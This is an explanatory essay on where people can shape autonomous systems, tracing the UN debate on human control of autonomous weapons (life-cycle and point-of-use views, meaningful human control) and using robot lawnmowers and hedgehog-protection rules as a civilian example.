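# Points where humans can shape the behaviour of autonomous systems

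## What a point of human influence is

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, carries out some of its functions without further human input. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis, some missiles and software agents that book travel. People still shape what such a system does. They do much of this months or years before the system runs, and some of it afterwards, when somebody reviews what went wrong and orders a change. Diplomats who discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2018 used the term "touch points" for the stages or activities at which people can influence a system's behaviour. The term also applies to civilian products. An engineer who chooses a robot lawnmower's blade guard, a city official who bans mowing at night and an owner who presses the stop button all influence the mower at different touch points.

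### Autonomy belongs to functions

A machine can be autonomous in one task and not in another. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) defined autonomy as the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input. He noted that people also use the word to describe the machine's relation to its human controller, its complexity, and the kind of task it performs. Scharre compared a toaster with a landmine. Both use simple mechanical switches and run without a human once somebody has activated them, but their risks are very different because their tasks differ. Autonomy is also distinct from intelligence. In remarks to a UN weapons meeting, published by the think tank CNAS (2015), Scharre noted that the chess computer Deep Blue played chess on its own even though it had no self-awareness.

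So the useful question is which functions run without a person. In *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2015 post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, the analyst Heather Roff counted roughly four functions in a weapon: moving (mobility), finding the way (navigation), picking out what to hit (targeting) and releasing the force (trigger). Designers can choose which of these to automate. A Samsung sentry gun on a defensive perimeter finds targets by heat and motion, but it cannot move, navigate or fire by itself. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers on its own, and sometimes navigates, but a person supplies the target as coordinates or a laser spot.

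People call both weapons "semi-autonomous", a term that conveys very little about what the human contributes. Roff illustrated the problem with "fire and forget" weapons such as the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radar emitters. The Harpy performs all four functions to some extent, but still counts as semi-autonomous because a human chose the type of target in advance. Roff asked whether, by that standard, a programmer who selects training data for a learning weapon has also selected its targets.

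There is no agreed list of functions. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, sorted them into mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability and health management. Roff later coded deployed weapons on about 20 variables, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The choice of list matters less than assessing each function separately. Governments accepted this function-by-function approach in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which describes autonomy as a spectrum and notes that a weapon's functions can have different degrees of it.

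A robot lawnmower's autonomy is similarly uneven across its functions. It moves and navigates by itself within a boundary that a person has set. The owner controls something like a trigger by choosing the hours when the blades run. The mower does almost no targeting, since it cuts whatever lies under it, even an animal.

### Who can step in

A second set of terms describes the person's role while the machine operates. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person supervises and can veto or stop its actions. With a human out of the loop, a person can't approve, veto or stop the machine's actions. *Offensive Autonomous Weapons* gives the Predator and Reaper drones as examples of weapons with a human in the loop. Its examples of weapons with a human on the loop are Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's Phalanx gun,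 which select and attack targets while an operator supervises.

These labels describe an arrangement between people and a machine, and the arrangement can change while the machine stays the same. A mower has a human on the loop while its owner sits on the terrace, near enough to press stop, but not at two in the morning when the owner is asleep. Writers also use the labels inconsistently. Scharre uses "in the loop" to mean that the machine pauses for human input. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) uses it for constant physical control, as when a driver steers a car.

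Firlej and Taeihagh studied how US authorities implement human control of weapons and self-driving vehicles, and distinguished direct control from indirect control. This distinction is more useful than the loop terms for most of what follows. Direct control is a person's ability to command or override the machine. Indirect control is assurance built in earlier through design, testing and rules, which gives people grounds to trust the machine when nobody is commanding it. A mower's stop button gives direct control, while a sensor that responds when someone lifts the mower gives indirect control and works even when the owner is out. The two also depend on each other, since an operator can override a machine only if an engineer has provided the means.

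Watching a system is different from influencing it. The Future of Life Institute defines monitoring as collecting information about what a system is doing, and control as the power to change it in real time. An owner at an upstairs window may see a robot mower heading for the flower bed but have no way to stop it.

### Four channels

Most indirect control reaches the machine, or the person using it, through one of four channels. A *design specification* is a written statement of what a system must do, what it must not do, and the conditions under which it may operate. A *standard* is a technical document that an expert body has agreed on; it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. *Regulation* is the set of binding rules from a public authority, backed by penalties or other legal consequences. *Marketing* is what a seller communicates to get people to buy and use the product,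 from its name to the demonstration video.

Points of human influence differ in who controls them and what they can change. Here, "setting" means the place, time of day and surroundings in which the system runs.

| Channel | Who holds it | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design specification | The maker, or a customer who orders a machine to measure | Before production, and again with a software update | The machine |
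| Standard | Expert committees of national and international standards bodies | During design and testing, before sale | The machine; also the user, through required warnings and manuals |
| Regulation | Legislatures, government agencies, city authorities | Before sale, as a condition of it, or during use | The machine, the user or the setting, depending on the rule |
| Marketing | The maker and the retailer | At purchase and for as long as the message sticks | The user |

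### What happens on the lawn

European hedgehogs look for food at dusk and at night. When threatened, they curl up and stay still, which gives them little protection from a mower's blade. The city of Bremen, in an order restricting robot mowers, observed that owners often use them at night because they run almost silently. The quiet design therefore led owners to run the mowers when hedgehogs are out feeding.

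The harm a robot mower does when it hits a hedgehog depends first on the mower's design. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021) tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs. Some models did extensive damage and some consistently did none. All the machines had the same job, so the makers' choices must explain a good part of the difference. None of the models could detect a carcass without touching it. The experiment cannot show how often mowers meet live hedgehogs in gardens, or how a live one would fare, but it does show that mowers can be designed to do less damage. If a maker required its mowers to detect small animals before contact, and achieved this, it would change the outcome at any hour without any effort from the owner.

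Standards shape machines indirectly, through the requirements they set for makers. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes one for robotic lawn mowers, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021). It includes tests with probes that stand in for the foot of a standing and of a kneeling child, requirements on how quickly the blades must stop, and provisions for sensors that respond to lifting, tilting, obstruction and rolling over. It covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes environmental aspects other than noise, so a mower can pass every test in it and still be one of the models that mangle hedgehogs. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* reports tests of a further 19 models, sets out a hedgehog safety test and proposes it for the European standard.

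Small numbers in these documents have physical consequences, and experts disagree about them. The British committee voted against the European version, which appeared in January 2015, because it thought 60 degrees was too large an angle for the lift sensor to operate at. As a member of the European standards body, the British Standards Institution (BSI) had to publish the text anyway, and it printed the objection in the foreword of its *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015). The text does not bind makers directly. Compliance is "one means" of meeting the safety requirements of the EU's machinery directive, so a maker may find another. Standards are also slow to take effect. The IEC committee recommended that countries wait at least 36 months after publication before adopting its text.

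A city council can act faster, though it usually has no control over the mower's blade. Since April 2025 Mainz has prohibited robot mowing from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise, according to the City of Mainz's *General ruling on the use of robotic lawnmowers remains in force* (2026). The mowers are as dangerous to hedgehogs as before, but the rule limits them to hours when few hedgehogs are about. Stadt Erlangen chose fixed hours for its ban, from seven in the evening to eight in the morning, and defined the machines covered solely by their ability to mow a given area autonomously and without remote control. Stadt Augsburg's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Verbot der nächtlichen Inbetriebnahme von Mährobotern* (2026) bans mowing at night but allows exemptions on application, for instance where the rule would place an unreasonable burden on someone. Towns in the state of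 Hesse have also introduced bans, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026).

It is harder to establish whether owners obey. Officials in Cologne, where a ban on night mowing took effect in October 2024, told Karlsruhe's administration that they had received no reports of violations. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the mowers are nearly silent and any offence would happen in a private garden after dark. Karlsruhe, which was still considering a ban, had also received no complaints about night mowing and no reports of injured hedgehogs.

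A motion in Karlsruhe also shows how one channel can depend on another. Its sponsors wanted a night ban and, to leave room for innovation, asked the administration to examine an exemption for mowers that demonstrably cause animals no harm. They conceded that no standards for such mowers existed. Without an agreed test, officials cannot readily verify a maker's claim that its mower is harmless.

Marketing influences the owner. TechRadar's headline *This new robot lawn mower comes with its own infrared hedgehog-spotter* presents a design feature as a reason to buy, and competition for such headlines may push other makers to add detectors. The headline could also persuade an owner that mowing at midnight is now safe, which would be true only if the detector works well in long grass and on young animals. The researchers who proposed the hedgehog test hope it will lead to a label that guides shoppers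 towards safer models, which would provide some evidence for the sales claim.

Governments can try persuasion themselves. Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposed a night ban on robot mowers, preferring to inform owners and encourage near-natural gardens. The cantonal parliament makes the final decision. Bern's approach leaves owners in control of the timer and tries to change what they know and how their gardens look.

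### How the question arose

In 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing against "killer robots". The same year, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, which defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" (quoted in Gubrud 2015). Governments took up the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. An early SIPRI paper listed nine governments that clearly supported a ban, including Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See, and three more that were open to one.

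The talks soon ran into the difficulty Roff had described, as delegations could not agree on where autonomy began. Many found it easier to discuss what people should do. The treaty's members convened a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which met in Geneva for ten days in 2018. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations report, some delegations doubted that any single notion, including "human in the loop", could serve as a "silver bullet" for describing the human role across a weapon's whole life.

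Three views of where human influence matters most emerged in these years. On the life-cycle view, people exercise control at many points, from the political decision to develop a system to the review of its use, and none is enough alone. The point-of-use view gives priority to the decision to act. Its slogan is "meaningful human control", which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) say in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* includes informed, conscious decisions by the operator. Supporters of the design view hold that people can build their intent into the machine beforehand, an idea with strong support in the US directive. If a robotic mower injured a hedgehog, a supporter of the life-cycle view would question the standards committee and the city council as well as the owner. A supporter of the point-of-use view would ask who was supervising the mower and could have stopped it, and a supporter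 of the design view would ask why the blades kept turning.

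## The life-cycle view: control is spread from policy to review after use

In 2017 the delegations in Geneva focused largely on the phrase "meaningful human control" without settling what it required. Gill (2020), the Indian ambassador who chaired the GGE in 2017 and 2018, recalled in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* that the phrase was attractive because it offered a way to secure compliance with the laws of war without negotiating new rules, and that it was distrusted for the same reason. In April 2018 the delegations instead went through the development and use of a weapon phase by phase and discussed what people do in each.

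The chair's slide for that meeting had four stages: research and development; testing and evaluation; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), some delegations wanted to add a stage at the beginning for national policy and the decision to buy weapons, and one at the end for evaluating how the weapon had performed. *Human control for human rights* (Acheson, 2018), a report from the August session, noted that a British working paper made the same two additions. The final United Nations report lists six touch points and numbers them from zero, probably because the new opening stage was placed before the existing four.

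The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, so no government blocked this list. But the agreement was modest. The group "considered" the six touch points, in the report's wording, and set no minimum of human control for any of them. Most of the detail about who does what comes from an annex that the chair prepared on his own responsibility. The annex records delegations' views, including some that others did not share.

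### What people can change at each stage

Political direction comes before design. Ministers, legislators and defence officials set national policy on weapons development and decide whether to develop or buy a particular kind of weapon. They have the widest choice of anyone in the life cycle because they can still decide against having the weapon. They also know the least about it, because nobody has built it yet and soldiers may end up using it in a country that nobody is considering at this stage.

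During research and development, software developers write the algorithms, technical experts design or train the software, and engineers build the hardware and fit the parts together. Their choices determine what the sensors respond to and what the machine then does. Delegations wanted designers to provide specific instruments and procedures that would let an operator intervene. Acheson reported Ireland's concern that social bias, including gender bias, could enter a weapon through its programming. The consensus text recommends bringing other disciplines into this stage, for example through independent ethics reviews, but only where feasible and with allowances for national security and commercial secrets.

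During testing, evaluation and certification, people look for faults in a weapon and can send it back for changes, attach conditions to its use or stop it. Test engineers run trials, certifying bodies decide whether the results are good enough, and military lawyers conduct a legal weapons review, a state's check of whether using a new weapon would break international law. The governments agreed that certification should, where feasible, cover "all likely or intended use scenarios", and that a modification which significantly changes how forces use a weapon also calls for a review. Some delegations counted legal reviews as part of the previous stage, research and development.

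Commanders, their staffs and the people who train the crews are responsible for deployment, training, and command and control. They decide who operates the system, where, for how long and for what purpose. Delegations used the term "subordination" here to mean that only people should frame, redefine or adjust the weapon's mission, and that people should make the specific decisions about when and where to use force. Some added that commanders must have a communication link with the weapon, even if it works only intermittently.

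At the stage of use and abort, operators activate and monitor the weapon, and they can affect only the attack at hand. The annex describes their control as the ability to understand what is going on and the option to override the machine. Delegations disagreed about which actions need a person. Japan, by Acheson's account, thought that a machine could select targets as long as a human initiated the attack, while others wanted people to control both steps. Under the consensus text, humans must remain responsible for the use of force, and "to the extent possible or feasible" this could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation.

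In post-use assessment, investigators, commanders and lawyers can establish who was responsible for an attack and demand changes to the weapon's next version, the training or the rules. They need evidence to do this, and delegations noted that accountability might require a weapon's actions to be recordable, auditable or explainable. Engineers would then have to build in a log years before any investigation.

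People at each stage depend on what others did earlier, and the governments affirmed that states should consider human responsibility "across the entire life cycle". Some delegations argued that dividing control in this way does not dilute responsibility, because accountability runs through all the stages. Whether it does so in practice depends on what happens to the last person in the chain.

### The sunrise diagram

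The chair drew the stages as a kind of pie chart, which delegates nicknamed the "sunrise". The UK later submitted a fuller version. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes this version as having three layers. The inner layer contains the six stages. The middle layer gives examples of activities in each stage, and the outer layer contains wider influences on the weapon's development and control, such as regulation and standards.

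The outer layer matters because it includes people who never handle the weapon. For example, engineers running a trial may have to follow a standard written by a committee that takes no part in the trial. Boardman and McNeish explain that one of the diagram's main aims is to show that many actors contribute to control, at different times and with different degrees of influence.

The chair's slide contained a solid line, which he used to make a point about jurisdiction: national frameworks could cover every area where people and machines interact, while international or industry-level regulation could be more limited. A government can make rules for its own laboratories, test ranges and barracks. A treaty body has no comparable access, and governments' repeated reservations about national security suggest that they did not intend to grant it. An industry association can write rules for design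 and testing but has no authority over troops.

Gill explained in a footnote that the slide does not mean research and testing lie beyond the reach of international rules. He compared industry standards, national regulations and international norms to "sliding doors", which can move to cover more or less of the life cycle, and said that the extent of international regulation was still open. His example was the legal weapons review. States that joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions have an international duty to conduct such reviews. They do so through domestic procedures, which apply the international rule to the development of a weapon.

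For cyber weapons, Gill proposed a similar division of labour. Industry would lead on standards for robust software, with governments as observers. States and industry could jointly develop norms on tracing attacks, which governments would then write into national law. Intergovernmental forums would continue to handle questions of international law. This is only one diplomat's proposal, but it shows how the outer layer of the diagram could be used to divide responsibilities as well as list influences.

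### An artillery shell that nobody can call back

One example that delegations presented to the GGE is an anti-tank artillery system in which people control only the choice of target area. Its warhead contains two metal-slug munitions instead of high explosive, and these must hit a target very precisely to be effective. Each munition has heat and radar sensors that can scan an area 200 metres in diameter. It attacks if the sensors detect a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can control the munitions or abort the attack after they are released. By 2018 the system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states.

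A circle 200 metres across covers about 31,400 square metres, more than four football pitches. The gun crew chooses the circle, and the sensors determine which vehicle inside it, if any, the munition strikes.

The crew's choice comes late in a series of human decisions. Officials have decided that their army should have a shell that finds its own target. Engineers have set the size of the search area and the combination of heat and radar signals that counts as a tank, which also determines what else could be mistaken for one. Somebody has specified that a munition that finds no target should destroy itself, so that it doesn't endanger whoever comes across it later. Reviewers in two states then had the chance to object and approved the weapon.

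Commanders add limits for a particular operation, such as forbidding the shell near a town or a busy road. The crew and its commander then choose where and when to fire, and their judgement must remain correct until the munitions have attacked a target or self-destructed. Suppose a bus drives into the circle just after the munitions separate. The crew can do nothing, even if an observer radios a warning, and the passengers' safety depends on whether the engineers' criteria exclude buses. Assessors can examine the site afterwards and recommend stricter firing rules or different sensor settings, but these changes can only protect people in later attacks.

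People therefore have considerable influence over this weapon, but they exercise nearly all of it before firing and none between release and impact. Some non-autonomous weapons also lack an abort function. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, points out that nobody controls a bullet after pulling the trigger. A crew can't control an ordinary shell after firing it either, but the shell lands roughly where they aimed it, whereas the anti-tank munition's point of impact depends on what its sensors detect.

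The presenter argued that the exchange was worthwhile because the munition's precision allowed a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead. This is plausible, but the United Nations report gives no figures for hits, misses or mistaken targets. The two reviews show only that two governments considered the weapon lawful, which does not rule out its striking the wrong vehicle.

In other examples from the same session, humans can influence the system at different points. In a system for clearing naval mines, underwater vehicles find the mines and a neutraliser disables them autonomously, but an operator on a mother ship can abort the mission. In a system that defends against rockets, artillery and mortars, automation provides the necessary speed while operators oversee it and can intervene. Anthony Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, suggested that the group consider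 where in the chain of decisions human involvement could acceptably end. The map of touch points shows that it ends at release for the tank shell, but includes no rule for deciding whether that is too early.

### How other schemes divide the work

Several governments and research groups have made their own maps of the life cycle. They agree on the rough order of the stages but differ over which ones to list separately.

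*UK Intervention*, a UK government statement to the GGE, emphasises who holds responsibility. It describes accountability measures that begin with the concept for a weapon and continue through development, legal assessment, acceptance into service and the decision to deploy. In these early stages the safeguards are mostly institutional: technical standards, acceptance tests, field trials and an analysis of how to divide tasks between people and the machine. After deployment, accountability rests with the trained operators, the commanders at every level and the specialists who advise them. The UN list contains the same stages but doesn't identify this handover from organisations to individuals.

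Devitt and Copeland (2021) report that Australia commits itself to a legal review of every new means and method of warfare, so that its forces operate weapons within acceptable "systems of control". A reviewer would therefore have to assess the controls around a weapon as well as the weapon itself. The same tank shell might pass in an army with trained crews and strict firing rules and fail in one without them.

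A NATO research group known as HFM-330 worked on human control for four years, and Boardman and McNeish set out its life cycle. Its stages correspond closely to the six touch points:

| UN touch point (2018) | NATO research group's stage | What the NATO version adds or stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Organisational culture, operational environment, law, policy and doctrine | Habits inside an organisation count as well as formal decisions |
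| Research and development | Design and development | Engineers should treat the loss of human involvement as a risk and review it regularly |
| Testing, evaluation and certification | Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Testers should assess human control itself, also where several systems work together |
| Deployment, training, command and control | Training, rehearsal and mission planning | Preparation for the particular threat, terrain and legal setting |
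| Use and abort | Mission execution | Limits set in advance count as control, alongside live intervention |
| Post-use assessment | Debrief | People need a way to report misuse and loss of control |

In the group's view, a weapon can go through the stages more than once. A system may need reassessment when policy or the battlefield changes, and engineers may have to redesign and retest it quickly in the field. Under the group's working description of human control, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence a system, so as to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, now or in the future. An engineer who limits a weapon's range two years before a battle therefore exercises control over that battle. The group also drafted sample design requirements from six dimensions of control, such as having enough time and understanding the situation.

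A list of stages has a weakness, which is that it can suggest one group of people working at a time. Verdiesen, de Sio and Dignum proposed a grid instead. It has three layers (governance, socio-technical and technical) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). "Socio-technical" refers to the way people and equipment work together, including training, procedures and the culture of an organisation. Boardman and McNeish filled in the grid with examples, some of which appear here:

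| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | International humanitarian law; legal weapons review | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of policy; sharing information with civil society |
| Socio-technical | Training; dividing tasks between people and machine | Operating procedures; recording who is responsible | Analysis of incidents; reports of failures and misuse |
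| Technical | System requirements; tests; checks on training data | Limits on behaviour for a given mission; monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Using collected data to retrain later versions |

The grid shows the technical work during deployment and the governance work after it, both of which a simple list can hide. It also helps reveal gaps. For the tank shell, the technical cell in the middle contains one substantial item, the choice of the target area, and monitoring can't lead to any action once the munitions are out. Anyone who defends the shell has to rely on the other cells. However, the grid doesn't weight its cells by importance, so a full row of policies counts for as much as a working abort button.

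*Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, by Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, observes that frameworks from the IEEE, a professional engineering association that publishes standards, often run from planning and design through operation to maintenance and decommissioning. The UN map has no separate stages for maintenance and decommissioning. This hardly matters for a shell, but when a machine receives new software every few months, maintenance can alter its behaviour as much as the original design did. An old machine that nobody maintains can also be dangerous.

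Dorsey and colleagues also warn that "life cycle" has two meanings. Engineers usually mean the sequence of phases that brings a system into operation. Lawyers and political scientists tend to mean the continuing interaction of people, institutions and technology, with no clear beginning or end. A delegate who hears that a state has "life-cycle governance" may picture regular legal scrutiny when the speaker means a schedule of engineering tests.

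### Why look before the moment of use

The Hoover Institution essay briefly argues for the life-cycle view. An autonomous weapon is most autonomous while it is in use. People have more control at earlier stages, and the most during political decisions, early ideas and early research. When an ordinary weapon causes a wrongful death, investigators can usually look for a user's error, a fault or bad intent. With an autonomous weapon, they will too often find that nobody present at the time had enough control to answer for what happened. If the law still requires a responsible human, investigators must also look at earlier stages.

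Boardman and McNeish give practical reasons why a human supervisor may fail at the moment of use. An enemy can jam the communications link, or an incoming missile may leave too little time for a human to react. The supervisor may also have to watch more machines than one person can follow, or the information may be too complex to grasp. In such cases, people may only be able to exercise control in advance, for example by limiting the area, duration and permitted actions, or by setting conditions under which the machine must shut down.

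Air accident investigation is a useful precedent for review after use. Investigators establish whether a user's error or a technical fault caused the crash, then use the records to find out who was responsible for the poor training or the failed part. Reviewing a weapon strike may be harder. Investigators of a civilian crash can often recover the wreckage and the logs, but an army may not hold the ground where its weapon struck.

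The life-cycle view also allows people to stop a project at several points. The Hoover essay recommends Human Readiness Levels, a way of judging whether a system is ready for the people who will use it. A weapon with excellent sensors would not move to the next stage while its operators still failed to recognise signs of a malfunction. Without this check, a project can pass every technical test and leave the operators' problems to the training staff, when it is too late to change the machine.

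IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle* aims to make this approach detailed enough for practical use. It is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements, to inform ethical discussion and to determine who is responsible across a system's whole life. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) starts even earlier, before anyone has committed to developing a system, and ends with review after use. It identifies twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across the life cycle, and concludes that the people involved at each stage face decisions that call for care and reflection.

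Control is greatest at the beginning only in the sense that early decisions have the widest scope. A minister can cancel a weapon and an engineer can halve its search area, and either decision affects every copy in every battle. But neither of them knows whether a bus will be on the road during a particular attack. A gun crew has far fewer options but much better information about what is on the road at the time. As Boardman and McNeish note, control in advance works only as far as people have foreseen the moral and legal problems that might arise. A designer can foresee a good deal about a munition that hunts tanks in a small area for a short time, but will miss many of the situations that could arise for a machine that patrols a city for a week.

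Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on legal weapons reviews, saw this weakness in the British position and published a letter about a 2020 British paper on the human role in autonomous warfare. The group agreed that people should be involved throughout a weapon's life, but objected that the paper's idea of control might concentrate too heavily on early research and development. It asked for more attention to how control would work in operations.

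The life-cycle view also matters politically. The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *JSP 936*, holds that any concept for a system could succeed or fail "depending on choices made potentially at any point during the system lifecycle". The ministry infers that it can't draw up a list of acceptable and unacceptable concepts. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK government called existing international humanitarian law and the existing regulatory framework suitable for new military capabilities, but insisted that human judgement would always be necessary in development and use. Together, these positions leave little room for banning a type of weapon in advance.

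A government can believe that control belongs at every stage of the life cycle and still decide, at the stage of political direction, that some weapons should not exist. According to Acheson, the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted people to keep control over programming, development, activation and operation, and also joined most states in holding that the selection and attack of targets must not be left to algorithms. Dorsey and colleagues argue that planners should first ask whether to use a system at all, and then how to use it responsibly.

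They also see a danger that the life cycle will become a checklist. An organisation can tick off every stage and look responsible without preventing any harmful use. Their main remedy is documentation from the planning phase onwards, covering the intended uses, assumptions about operations, test methods, known limits, human reviews and lessons from deployment. For the tank shell, a commander could learn from this file, rather than guess, which vehicles the sensors had confused with tanks in trials, and could then keep the shell away from roads where those vehicles travel.

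Governments have not agreed on how much human control is enough. Gill reports that in 2019 the GGE added a principle that human-machine interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages" of a weapon's life. This interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law, and its extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Under that wording, one government can argue that thorough testing makes up for a missing abort function, while another can argue that nothing makes up for its absence in some weapons.

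## The point-of-use view: what counts is the decision to act

Supporters of the point-of-use view hold that influence at earlier stages can't replace human judgement about a particular attack in a particular place. Officials and engineers can't foresee who will be near the target on the day, which the law of war requires somebody to consider. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the GGE in 2019 that autonomous weapons prevent combatants from making these judgements in context and spread moral responsibility for the use of force too thinly.

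Article 36, the campaign group that criticised the British emphasis on early development, supplied much of the legal argument. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify that the target is military, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and cancel the attack if circumstances turn out to be different. Because these duties fall on people, Article 36 (2016) inferred that a person must exercise legal judgement over each individual attack. A weapon that responds to heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process, not applying the law, and the commander must anticipate the results. If the weapon then goes on to another attack, a person must judge that one too and be able to stop it.

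The argument doesn't depend on how well the machine performs, which is the point its opponents dispute. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, describe two schools of thought among experts at a workshop they held in Stockholm. One school thinks engineers may eventually build weapons that can meet the legal requirements, so that users would need less control during an attack. The other thinks the law demands human value judgements however good the technology becomes. Proportionality is the hardest case for the engineers because nobody can easily put a number on expected civilian deaths or on the value of destroying a radar station, and there is no fixed ratio for weighing one against the other.

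A weakness of the legal argument is that "attack" has no fixed size. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects. If a commander could describe a week-long search of a whole province as one attack, a single decision at the beginning would satisfy the rule. The group feared that autonomous weapons would encourage commanders to stretch the term in this way, and that the lawyers who review new weapons would then judge them by the looser definition. Boulanin and colleagues take an attack to begin when somebody activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits its target description is in danger. Other lawyers say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. If an attack begins at activation, the person who activates the weapon has to consider everything it could hit until it stops.

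### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013, when it examined British policy. A defence minister had promised parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from the minister's department described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that somebody always sets some parameters for a mission, even with a fully autonomous weapon. A promise of human control therefore has to require more than that.

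The call for "meaningful" human control rests on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, isn't really in control. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) used the second premise to argue against labels such as "in the loop", since this person would be in the loop and still decide nothing. Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments worked out what human control must include, and that the phrase was meant to start that work.

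The original demand was for meaningful human control *over individual attacks*. By 2014 many people had dropped the last three words, and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that they understood the shorter phrase differently, some as control over weapon systems and others as control over the systems' critical functions. Human Rights Watch (2016) used it for control over selecting and engaging targets. The omission is important to the dispute with the life-cycle camp because a government that has designed, tested and regulated a weapon carefully can plausibly claim meaningful control over the system, even if nobody exercises any judgement about a given attack.

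In 2013 Article 36 asked for adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. By 2016 it had expanded the list to four conditions:

- The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should respond in expected ways, fail without causing the outcomes people want to avoid, and be something its users can understand.
- The user must have accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings. This includes which objects will trigger the weapon, whether or not the commander wants to hit them.
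- A person must judge and act in good time, and may need to be able to intervene later, because information about the surroundings goes out of date.
- Somebody must be accountable. This applies to the commander and also to the organisations that make and maintain the technology.

Area and time directly affect the second and third conditions. The larger the area a weapon searches and the longer it operates, the less its user can know about what it will encounter. This holds only between environments of similar complexity, since a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a few streets. Article 36 deliberately set no maximum area or duration. Reviewers can use its list to decide what to ask about a weapon, but until governments agree on thresholds, two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions.

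### Three ways to limit a weapon

Boulanin and colleagues turned the general demand into practical measures. Something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so its user doesn't know exactly what it will strike, where or when. To make up for this, they argue, the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and exercise judgement and intent in the specific attack. The report sorts the measures into three kinds of control.

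Controls on the *weapon's parameters* restrict what it may do. The most important parameter is the type of target. A weapon that attacks only incoming missiles or warships carries less risk than one that attacks trucks, because missiles and warships are military by nature, while civilians also use trucks. Users can also keep the weapon in one place, activate it for only a short period, or mark schools and hospitals as off-limits. A fail-safe can make it shut down, return or destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area or malfunctions.

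Controls on the *environment of use* keep civilians away from the weapon. Navies can declare and enforce an exclusion zone for civilian ships, and soldiers can put up fences, warning signs or loudspeakers on land. Armed forces already take these steps around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and some air defences. These measures work much less well in a city, where people have to go out for food.

Controls through *human-machine interaction* let people supervise the weapon and intervene, for example by vetoing a target or pressing a button to switch the weapon off. An off button needs a working communications link and somebody who is watching. Any delay on the link, which may range from milliseconds to minutes, reduces the supervisor's control. A timer that switches the weapon off after an hour is a different kind of control, a limit on the weapon's parameters.

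Staffing also matters. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely: Nh = Nv + Np + 1, where Nh is the number of humans, Nv is the number of vehicles, Np is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. By this formula, one robot with a camera and a gun needs four people, which weakens the common assumption that autonomy saves staff.

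The right mix of controls depends on the weapon, the place and the users. A soldier can surrender at any moment, and attacking them then becomes unlawful, so a weapon aimed at people is likely to need human supervision in every case. In a few narrow situations, a weapon aimed at equipment may not need supervision if the other controls make its user reasonably certain that no protected person is at risk.

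The point-of-use view requires the people responsible for an attack to set or confirm its limits with knowledge of the circumstances, though it doesn't always require them to fire the weapon themselves. Boulanin and colleagues criticised the tendency in the UN talks to treat every phase of the life cycle as equally important. They wrote that human involvement in earlier stages "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use".

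### Is planning an attack enough?

The Dutch government defended a more permissive position, the "wider loop". On this account, commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack, and the weapon may then select and strike targets without further human involvement. This has some appeal because planners can study a target for days, with maps and legal advice, while an operator watching a screen may have only seconds.

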